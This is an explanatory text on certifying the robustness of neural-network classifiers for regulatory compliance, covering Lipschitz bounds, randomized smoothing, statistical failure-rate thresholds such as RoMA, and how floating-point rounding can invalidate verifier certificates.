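A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the input moves by an l2 distance of ε, the margin changes by at most L times ε. The certificate follows immediately:

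$$\text{margin}(x) > L\,\varepsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ \text{no change of size } \varepsilon \text{ or less alters the class}$$

With more than two classes, the test has to succeed against each rival class, and each pair of classes has its own L.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) explains how to compute L from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the operator norms of the layers before the last bounds how much a change in the input can grow before it reaches the last layer. Multiplying that product by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors gives L.

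In the small network, the first layer lengthens every vector by √2 and the output weights (−2, 1) have length √5, so L is their product, √10, or about 3.16. The margin at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.4, so the certified l2 radius is 0.4/3.16, or about 0.126. This happens to be the exact distance to the nearest class change. At (0.3, 0.6) the margin is 0.7 and the same L certifies a radius of 0.22, but the nearest class change is 0.41 away. L has to hold where the margin changes fastest, so it is too cautious everywhere else. Depth makes this worse, because the margin can change as fast as the product allows only if each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

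The main advantage is speed, because L is the same for every input. The supplier computes it once, and certifying a new image then takes a subtraction and a comparison for each rival class. A hospital could have a certificate for each patient's X-ray as soon as the network has classified it. However, engineers have to train the network to keep L small. Cullen and colleagues add that these methods support fewer architectures than randomized smoothing and often produce smaller radii, though they can be ten times faster.

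The certificate is invalid if L is too small. Many implementations estimate the operator norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much it grows. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues point out that power iteration does not guarantee soundness here.

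Tobler and colleagues also found plain bugs in an existing certifier. They took a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour and true L essentially unchanged. The certifier computed a tiny L and certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at l2 radius 1.58. The researchers constructed adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug made the program certify, at any radius, every input for which the network gives all classes the same score.

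To fix this, they wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Few suppliers will do the same. But an assessor who receives an implausibly good figure should first try an ordinary attack on the certified images, which takes little effort and would have shown that this figure was wrong.

### Randomized smoothing

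Randomized smoothing does not look inside the network at all. What it certifies is the majority vote of the original classifier f over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel. This vote is a new classifier, g. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the standard formula for the l2 radius within which the output of g cannot change:

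$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here p_A is the probability that f outputs the winning class on a noisy copy, p_B is the probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, most implementations use the simpler R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the winner's share of the votes cannot fall far. More precisely, a move of l2 length d lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d/σ. This is another Lipschitz argument, but here the constant, 1/σ, depends only on the noise and not on the network.

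Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it:

1. It runs f on a small number of noisy copies to pick a candidate class.
2. It runs f on n fresh copies, typically 10,000 to 100,000, and counts the votes k for that class.
3. It computes the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A, which is Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1), a quantile of the beta distribution. The bound is valid with probability at least 1 − α.
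4. If the bound is 0.5 or less, it abstains. Otherwise it puts the bound into the radius formula.

With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a lower bound of 0.99 requires roughly 99,100 votes.

Sampling also caps the radius. If the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. No network can get a larger radius with these settings, however robust it is. A million copies would raise the cap only to about 2.2. Increasing σ raises the cap proportionally but also makes the images harder to classify.

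α applies to each image separately, so at α = 0.001 the expected number of invalid bounds among the supplier's 1,000 test images is at most one.

**The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f.** f may have an adversarial example very close to an image at which g has a large certified radius. For the certificates to apply, the hospital has to run g, with the same σ and a vote for every X-ray. If the supplier ships f because it is faster, none of the 700 certificates applies to the product. A hospital that runs g still votes with a limited number of noisy copies, often about 100, so the system will occasionally abstain and can, with small probability, return a different class from the one g assigns.

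Although the theorem holds for any f, the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images accurately. Engineers can train f on noisy images or first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network also used to generate images. The second approach is now common and lets a supplier keep an existing classifier. Certification also takes a lot of computing power. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) needed about 14 seconds on a high-end graphics card to certify one small image using 10,000 noisy copies.

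### Is Laplace-Bridged Smoothing a proof?

Lin and colleagues propose a shortcut that would remove both obstacles. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they report 75.2% certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0 with a network trained without noise. Certification took 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. If these certificates were valid, most other methods for l2 certification would be obsolete.

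Laplace-Bridged Smoothing avoids running the network on noisy copies of the image. It replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the clean image and calculates how noise would spread through that approximation to the class scores. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution to the result, draws 100,000 samples from it, counts how often the top class wins, and puts the Clopper–Pearson bound into the usual radius formula.

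The smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on how often the real network predicts the class under noise. The Clopper–Pearson step instead bounds how often the class wins in draws from the Dirichlet distribution. Drawing more samples tightens that bound but does not bring the Dirichlet frequency closer to the network's.

The paper proves a theorem about approximation error, but it covers only the step from the Gaussian distribution of scores to the Dirichlet distribution. The paper does not calculate a constant in the theorem, and the method does not subtract the error from its bound. The paper also gives no bound on the error of the linear approximation, which it justifies for small noise. But at σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical l2 length of about 28, many times the radii that the method certifies. The approximation also changes from image to image,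 whereas the randomized smoothing theorem applies to the votes of one fixed classifier at two nearby images.

The paper's results suggest that the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certifies 8.4% of images at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0. The reported figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing are 85.4% and 75.2%. To certify a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5, the network must classify at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly. The new method's result implies that the network does this for three quarters of the images, but direct sampling, which runs the network on noisy copies and counts the results, could not confirm it for any image. Direct sampling with 100,000 copies is accurate to well under one percentage point, so the two results cannot both describe the same smoothed network. The discrepancy is probably because the approximation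 is centred on the network's scores for the clean image, and so mostly reproduces the clean accuracy.

The result is an estimate, and apparently a poor one for networks trained without noise. Lin and colleagues claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. They fault an earlier shortcut, which also replaced sampling with a surrogate, for "lacking formal guarantees", but the same objection applies to their method. A proof would require them to bound the total approximation error for each image and subtract it from the estimate of p_A, which might leave nothing at these noise levels. A supplier could still use the method to screen images with less computation before certifying them by direct sampling, but it should not report the resulting radii as certified.

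### Certified accuracies on standard images

The table gives recent results for methods whose guarantees hold. The l-infinity figures, from Ladner and colleagues, are for networks trained to be verifiable and then checked with α,β-CROWN. The l2 figures, from Sun and colleagues, are for smoothing with a diffusion model as denoiser, 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

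| Dataset | Certified radius | Method | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 2/255 | Verifier | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | Verifier | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity 1/255 | Verifier | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 28.6% |
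| ImageNet | l2 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | l2 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | l2 2.0 | Smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 24.0% |

These radii are small. An l-infinity radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two steps on a 256-level scale. An l2 radius of 1.0 does not cover brightening the supplier's whole image by one such step. Even so, certifying at these radii greatly reduces accuracy. The network certified at 8/255 misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which would be unacceptable in most regulated products.

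The supplier's 70% at l2 radius 1.0 is higher than any figure in the table at that radius, but this is not suspicious in itself, because the supplier's model chooses between two classes, "fracture" and "no fracture", instead of 1,000. The 70% probably comes from smoothing, the usual method for l2 radii on images of this size.

Certified accuracy can also understate a network's true robust accuracy. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, which is not in the table, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of images and timed out on another 14.3%, so the true share of correct and robust images could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The supplier should therefore report timeouts separately from failures.

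In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ determines the radii at which a classifier certifies well. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 gives the best results at radius 0.5 but certifies nothing at 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 noisy copies is 0.8. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the radius certified for the choice of σ and the radius certified for the class, and the two error probabilities add up. After further training of the classifier, this method reaches a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0. It covers a wider range of radii, but a fixed σ of 0.25 still does better at 0.5, so a supplier that knows which radius matters may be better off with a fixed σ.

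### Why the average certified radius is a poor summary

Papers on smoothing often reduce all this to the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test images, counting zero for every image that the classifier gets wrong or cannot certify. This average leaves out the information an assessor needs.

Suppose one classifier certifies every image at radius 0.5, and another certifies 30% of images at radius 1.9 and the rest not at all. Their average certified radii are 0.50 and 0.57, so the second classifier ranks higher on this measure although it has no certificate for 70% of images.

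The radius formula makes this kind of result more likely. At σ = 0.5, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to its radius, about the same as raising it from 50% to 78%. A developer who trains for a high average radius can therefore gain as much from images whose votes are already nearly unanimous as from difficult images, even though the difficult ones matter more in medicine.

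The CIFAR-10 results that Sun and colleagues report show that two classifiers with nearly the same average certified radius can perform very differently in use. The average certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it can be approximated from their figures. It is a little under 0.5 for both σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0. But at radius 0, the σ = 0.25 classifier gets 86.6% of images right and the σ = 1.0 classifier only 48.0%. At radius 0.5, their certified accuracies are 57.0% and 32.2%.

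Certified accuracy at a radius chosen in advance is a better headline figure, and the full curve of certified accuracy against radius is better still. The radius should be fixed before testing because a provider that has seen the curve can pick one that makes almost any classifier look good. Fixing it early also fits the AI Act's requirement that providers set their metrics and thresholds before testing.

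### Choosing a method

For a small network with few inputs, such as one that reads a dozen sensors, complete verification is the obvious choice. It gives a definite answer, can check properties other than a stable class, and usually finishes at this size. It can also work for image classifiers with millions of parameters, particularly for l-infinity changes, if the supplier trained the network with verification in mind. Without such training, the attempt often wastes computing time.

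Lipschitz certification makes sense when the product needs a certificate for each new input at runtime. The supplier must choose it before training and accept smaller certified radii.

Randomized smoothing is the fallback for large networks, unusual architectures and models that the supplier can run but not inspect. It is often the only practical option for l2 radii on full-size images. But the supplier must deploy the smoothed classifier instead of the original network, every prediction takes many times more computation, and each certificate has a small probability of being wrong. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for the X-ray supplier, since a hospital can wait a few seconds for a result, but they would not be for an emergency brake.

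## Setting a failure rate as the legal threshold

A regulator could limit how often a system may fail instead of specifying which disturbances it must withstand. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification procedure of this kind. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε. The domain is the range of variations, such as sensor noise or different phrasing, within which the system must behave consistently. The developer then uses a statistical tool to compute an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system receives a certificate if that bound is no higher than δ.

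The AI Act and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 both let the provider set the threshold. Levy and Perl want an authority to set it publicly before anyone tests the system. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects the accident rate that society tolerates for the sake of mobility but does not make every driver safe. Their other model is civil aviation, where the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, this limit implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

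### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The second stage relies on two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the first, whose name stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It estimates how likely a random change to one input is to produce a confident wrong answer:

1. It makes random changes of up to ε to the input, typically 1,000 times, and runs the network on each changed copy.
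2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any class other than the original one.
3. It uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution.
4. If they do not, it applies the Box–Cox transform, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable power λ, and repeats the test. If the scores fail again, RoMA stops without a result.
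5. From the mean and standard deviation, it calculates the probability that a score exceeds a set confidence threshold, such as 60%.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of 95.9% and a failure probability of 4.1%.

Under this definition, a wrong answer with less than 60% confidence is not a failure, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. If the X-ray supplier's device gives no such warning, its file should count those answers as failures. Levy and Perl use δ for both this confidence threshold and the acceptable failure probability, so a compliance file should give the two numbers different names.

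RoMA covers one input at a time. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole class. The tool draws sample images of the class, discards any that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. For a CIFAR-10 network tested with 100 images per class, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The same network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test images, and the scores exclude these errors.

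To bound the error of the average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent values all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by more than t is at most

$$2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 100 images and an error of 5 percentage points, this limit comes to 1.21, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. The tool would need 738 images to guarantee that error at 95% confidence. Yet Levy and colleagues report that the chance of exceeding 5 points is below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for airplanes. They got these figures by replacing the range from 0 to 1 with a much narrower one, five standard deviations either side of the observed scores.

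Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible value, and a range estimated from the sample does not guarantee this. Suppose 6% of airplane images had a robustness score of zero. About one in 500 samples of 100 images would miss all of them, and the average would then be off by 6 points. The reported probability for airplanes, by contrast, corresponds to one in 200,000.

### The evidence for RoMA's accuracy

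In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that splits the input space into regions until it can calculate the exact share of inputs that violate a property. Calculating that share is harder than ordinary verification, which only has to establish whether any violation exists. The table shows the six networks on which Exact Count finished, all small and synthetic.

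| Exact failure share | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count time | RoMA time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 s | 487 s |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 s | 458 s |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 s | 466 s |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 s | 444 s |

RoMA was never off by more than one percentage point. It was faster on four of the six networks, and its running time stayed near eight minutes. Exact Count timed out after 24 hours on a seventh synthetic network and on all five aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu), where RoMA took at most 16 minutes. RoMA's results on those five therefore can't be compared with exact ones, although Levy and Perl name ACAS Xu as an example of networks small enough for exact counting.

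The agreement is good, but the lowest failure share in the comparison is about 10%. An error of one percentage point is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. A developer could also measure a 10% failure share without a normal distribution, by counting the roughly 100 failures expected in 1,000 samples.

Levy and Katz's original experiment also included enough network runs to measure the average failure probabilities by simple counting. They ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 1,000 random changes each, ten million runs in total, and found averages between 0.61% for trucks and 2.89% for cats.

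The normality assumption also fails fairly often. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of images had normally distributed scores before the Box–Cox transform. With the transform, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of images in one experiment and 82% in another. If the remaining images are less robust, an average that excludes them overstates robustness.

Text is more difficult. Levy and colleagues (2025) also tested two versions of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors by replacing single characters, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transform. Their estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. However, they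 could calculate the true values only because there are few enough possible one-character errors to test them all, which makes an estimate unnecessary.

Levy and Perl accept that RoMA gives no formal assurance when the scores are not normally distributed. They suggest either testing every input or redefining ε until the scores become normal, for example by replacing typing errors with word substitutions. Redefining ε is a bad idea for a legal threshold, because users will go on making typing errors whether or not the tool can analyse them, and the authority was supposed to fix ε in advance. Levy and Perl do at least require the certificate to flag the parts of the domain it leaves out.

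### How many trials a threshold needs

With 1,000 sampled inputs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about 4.3 percentage points in either direction. Even if a network never failed in 1,000 trials, this inequality would not rule out a failure rate of around 4%.

When each trial either passes or fails, and failures are rare, an exact calculation does much better. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound that randomized smoothing uses. The table shows how many failure-free trials a tester needs to establish an upper limit on p at 95% confidence.

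| Upper limit on failure rate | Exact bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

Levy and Perl write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for a failure-rate limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They do not give the result, which is 2.3 billion billion images. A computer running at 1,000 images a second would need about 73 million years to process them.

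Three billion trials, by contrast, would take that computer 35 days, so a developer could directly test random changes to a single image, even for a failure rate of one in a billion. But the trials must be independent and representative of the claim. Even if the X-ray supplier ran three million noisy copies of each of its 1,000 test images, all three billion trials would come from only 1,000 X-rays. If 1,000 independent cases produce no failures, they support an upper limit of only about 0.3% on the failure rate for new patients.

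Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to test a continuously running system in real time. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission means an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester with one unit would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and one with 10,000 units would wait 114 years. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

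RoMA appears to need only 1,000 samples because it doesn't have to observe a failure. It fits a normal curve to the samples' scores and calculates the failure probability from the tail. On a normal curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 scores is typically only a little over three above it. There are no data between those two points, so the result depends entirely on the assumption that the scores keep following the curve. The Anderson–Darling test can't check this assumption because it uses only the same 1,000 scores.

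For example, suppose one random change in 100,000 triggers an error unrelated to the rest of the distribution. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such change. In that case, the scores would pass the normality test and RoMA could report a failure probability of one in a billion, although the true figure would be 10,000 times higher.

Littlewood and Strigini raised a related objection to predictions about ordinary software. They argued that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress grows too large, so engineers cannot rely on continuity when they validate it. The objection is somewhat weaker for neural networks, whose outputs usually change gradually with their inputs. But adversarial examples show that small regions of error exist, and Levy and Perl themselves warn that sampling could miss one and lead to "falsely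 certifying an unsafe system".

### Three quantities that files confuse

Even a perfect estimate from RoMA would not be the number most readers of a compliance file expect. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes between the worst case, the probability of failure under random changes, and the reliability of a complete system.

| Quantity | Question | Suitable evidence |
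|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robustness | Can any change within the limit alter the class? | Verifier, Lipschitz bound, randomized smoothing |
| Failure probability under random perturbation | What share of random changes within the limit alters the class? | Counting failures in a random sample; RoMA if its assumption holds |
| Failure rate in use | How often does the system fail, per hour or per demand? | Tests on fresh cases, field data and an analysis of the whole system |

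Randomized smoothing belongs in the first row despite its random noise, as Zhao points out, because its purpose is to certify a radius.

The small two-input network from the discussion of bound propagation shows how the first two quantities differ. At the input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.12, the network is not robust in the worst case. The allowed inputs that it classifies differently form a triangle in one corner of the square of allowed inputs and take up 1/54 of the square's area. The failure probability under uniform random changes is therefore about 1.9%.

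The difference between the effects of random noise and an attack grows with the number of inputs. For example, a linear classifier might give equal weight to all 150,528 numbers in one of the supplier's images, with each number allowed to change by up to ε. Random changes mostly cancel out, but an attacker can push every number in the harmful direction and move the margin by √(3 × 150,528) = 672 times its standard deviation under uniform random noise. If the margin is six of these standard deviations, noise changes the class less than once in a billion trials, while an attacker can change it by shifting each number by 0.9% of ε.

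A system's failure rate in use depends on more than its neural network. Zhao explains that engineers express this rate per unit of time for systems that work continuously, such as flight control, and per demand for systems that respond to a signal, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For the X-ray classifier, the natural measure is the probability of a harmful error per patient, which includes fractures the network misses on clear images but excludes errors the radiologist corrects. Zhao says that finding a rigorous way to derive a claim about the system from the network's robustness is an open research problem.

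### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with the camera of an automatic emergency braking system. The authority sets δ at one in a billion per hour of operation and divides it among three kinds of disturbance, which are glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise in the sensor:

$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta$$

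Here ε_i is the range of one disturbance and ω_i is a weight for how often the car encounters it. The developer then runs gRoMA on images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.

Levy and Perl report no measurements or network results for the example, and they describe the weights for glare and scratches only as high and low. They call the example a structured proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work. Their conclusion that the procedure "produces a concrete, auditable certificate" for the braking system is therefore premature.

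The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and gRoMA estimates a probability per altered image. For small probabilities, Butler and Finelli's conversion amounts to dividing the hourly limit by the number of inputs per hour. At ten images a second, a limit of one in a billion per hour becomes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, or roughly one in 36 trillion.

This assumes that the images fail independently and that every failure counts. A real braking system combines several images, so one missed detection may do no harm, but low sun can cause a hundred failures in a row. Someone has to model these effects before comparing gRoMA's output with δ. gRoMA also discards images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, so a detector that regularly overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing could still pass.

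### Arguments for a public threshold

The first stage of the proposal is stronger than the second. Deciding how many missed fractures are acceptable is a value judgment, and a public δ would take that decision away from the company that sells the classifier. It would also let patients and doctors dispute the figure without disputing the statistics.

A statistical test of this kind doesn't require access to the network's weights or design, so an authority could test a product even if its supplier refuses to disclose them, and repeat the test after an update. The result is a pass or a fail, and a second tester can challenge it by running the same procedure, which is easier than refuting most of the documents in a technical file.

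None of these advantages depends on RoMA. *PRoA* (Zhang, 2022) also treats the network as a black box and bounds its failure probability without assuming a particular distribution of scores. An authority could require a method like this, or simple counting, and set limits that such methods can establish. A limit of 0.1% is less strict than aviation's, but 2,995 trials without a failure would support it.

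### Objections

A regulator that limits the failure rate would also have to specify the distribution of disturbances. Levy and Perl have the authority fix ε, but a failure probability also depends on how likely each change within ε is. By default, RoMA treats all of these changes as equally likely, which is rarely realistic. Brightening the supplier's whole image by ε is allowed, but independent random changes to its 150,528 numbers almost never have that effect. The average brightness of the noisy copies varies by only about ε/672, so the test provides practically no evidence about changes in exposure, one of the most common variations in X-rays. The braking example avoids this default by simulating realistic disturbances, but then whoever writes the simulation largely determines the result.

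The framework also excludes attackers, as Levy and Perl state explicitly. RoMA treats failures as random malfunctions, like those of a jet engine. A certificate could therefore help a provider with paragraph 4 of Article 15, on errors and faults, but not with paragraph 5, on attacks. As the linear classifier shows, a network can be easy to attack even when its failure probability under random noise is extremely low.

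Conditions can change after approval. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Levy and Perl agree that a certified failure rate no longer holds once conditions fall materially outside those tested. They propose a monitor that detects such conditions and switches the system to a safe fallback, along with a new certificate after every material update. There would also need to be evidence that the monitor works, because the system won't switch to the fallback if the monitor misses unfamiliar conditions.

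Repeated attempts at certification also make it more likely that a system over the limit will pass by chance. Levy and Perl envisage developers who fail the test, retrain the network and try again. At 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate is just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing any one test. After 14 independent attempts with slightly different versions, the chance that at least one has passed is over 50%. The rules would need to require a record of every attempt and more evidence after each failure.

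### Testing on fresh cases

An earlier proposal deals with some of these problems by testing real cases instead of altered copies. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised the draft AI Act for requiring a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells a certificate for AI systems along the lines they recommend. They want every conformity assessment to include three elements:

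- a definition of the application precise enough that someone could draw random cases from it
- minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks
- a statistical test on independent random cases that played no part in the system's development

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible X-ray, so the definition is a procedure for collecting one case at a time. The supplier's definition might specify the scanner models, body parts, patient positioning and the hospitals that cases are drawn from. Two experts who read it independently should understand it the same way.

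Unlike RoMA, this kind of test measures whether the answer is correct, and it needs no assumption about the shape of a distribution's tail. It is also practical when the failure limit is moderate. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 5% of fractures, a tester needs 59 fresh X-rays with fractures if the classifier misses none, or 153 if it misses three. Experts would have to establish the true diagnosis for each X-ray. Nessler and colleagues accept that higher confidence requires a great many cases, and they consider the effort unavoidable for many applications. They also accept that random testing cannot measure resistance to attackers, whose inputs usually lie outside the ordinary distribution of cases.

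They particularly criticize fixed test sets for certification. Once developers know that a set of images determines whether they can sell their product, information about those images will end up in training, and the results will no longer predict performance on new patients. The X-ray supplier's 1,000 test images have this weakness if its engineers used them to choose between versions of the network. A notified body that followed the proposal would have to sample new X-rays for each assessment and keep them from the supplier until the network was final.

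## Checking that the certificate holds for the deployed system

Most robustness proofs assume exact real numbers, but the hospital's computer stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. If the predicted class first changes just outside the certified radius, rounding can move that change inside it.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In float64, the standard 64-bit number format:

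$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0$$

$$(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

The format keeps 53 significant bits, so just above 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, it can represent only even numbers. The computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³ and loses the 1. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. In float32, the 32-bit format that many networks use, the same rounding occurs at 2²⁴, about 16.8 million.

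Running a neural network mostly means computing long sums, and engineers rarely control the order of the additions. A graphics processor splits each sum among many cores, and software libraries split it differently depending on the chip and the batch size (the number of images processed at once). Two hospitals running a network with the same weights can therefore get slightly different scores for the same X-ray.

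The program that computes the certificate can also make rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier Lipschitz certifier rounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights down to zero, and so certified every output at every radius. Their own formally verified certifier avoids this by calculating with exact fractions, but its proof still assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic, a gap they leave to future work.

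### Evidence that rounding can break certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the complete verifier MIPVerify against five ways of running the same network, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics card. They darkened 32 handwritten digits from MNIST and 32 photographs from CIFAR-10 until the verifier only just declared each one robust. For each image and implementation, they then searched for a nearby image that the implementation put in another class. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of which involved one graphics-card method that gives up some accuracy for speed.

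Complete verifiers are particularly vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify right up to the point where the class changes. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits as robust but none of the darkened ones, so its conservative bounds left some room for rounding. Jia and Rinard could still make it issue a false certificate when they chose the network's weights themselves. They also warn against certifying a slightly larger radius than necessary as a safety margin, because the extra distance is not guaranteed to be enough.

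*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, ICML 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as the deployed computer runs it, in every order of addition the computer might use.

Theoretical soundness provably does not imply practical soundness, as the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 shows. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets interval bounds that contain only the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s separately rounds each one away and returns 2⁵³, which lies outside those bounds.

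Szász and colleagues then built networks that exploit the difference. They gave an ordinary digit classifier an added component that responds to numerical properties of the computer and changes the network's answers. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another responded to the order of addition, which varies with the batch size. On one graphics-card setup, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

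The researchers ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images, including β-CROWN, which the winner of VNN-COMP builds on. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in the networks that respond to precision and in the hardest of three networks that respond to the order of addition, although they all caught it in the easiest of those three. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so its failure has been proven possible but not yet observed in use.

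An attacker needs control of the weights to do this, which is a realistic concern if the X-ray supplier buys its network from another developer. That developer could meet a warranty of 70% certified accuracy, computed with the agreed tool, and still deliver a network that fails on the hospital's hardware.

Murray also found that a Lipschitz certifier was not conservative enough to absorb the rounding errors of ordinary networks. For three image classifiers, Murray found inputs that the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues certifies as robust, even though the deployed network assigns a different class to another input within the certified distance. The size of these counterexamples depends on the number format.

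| Format | Significant bits | l2 size of the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 11 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

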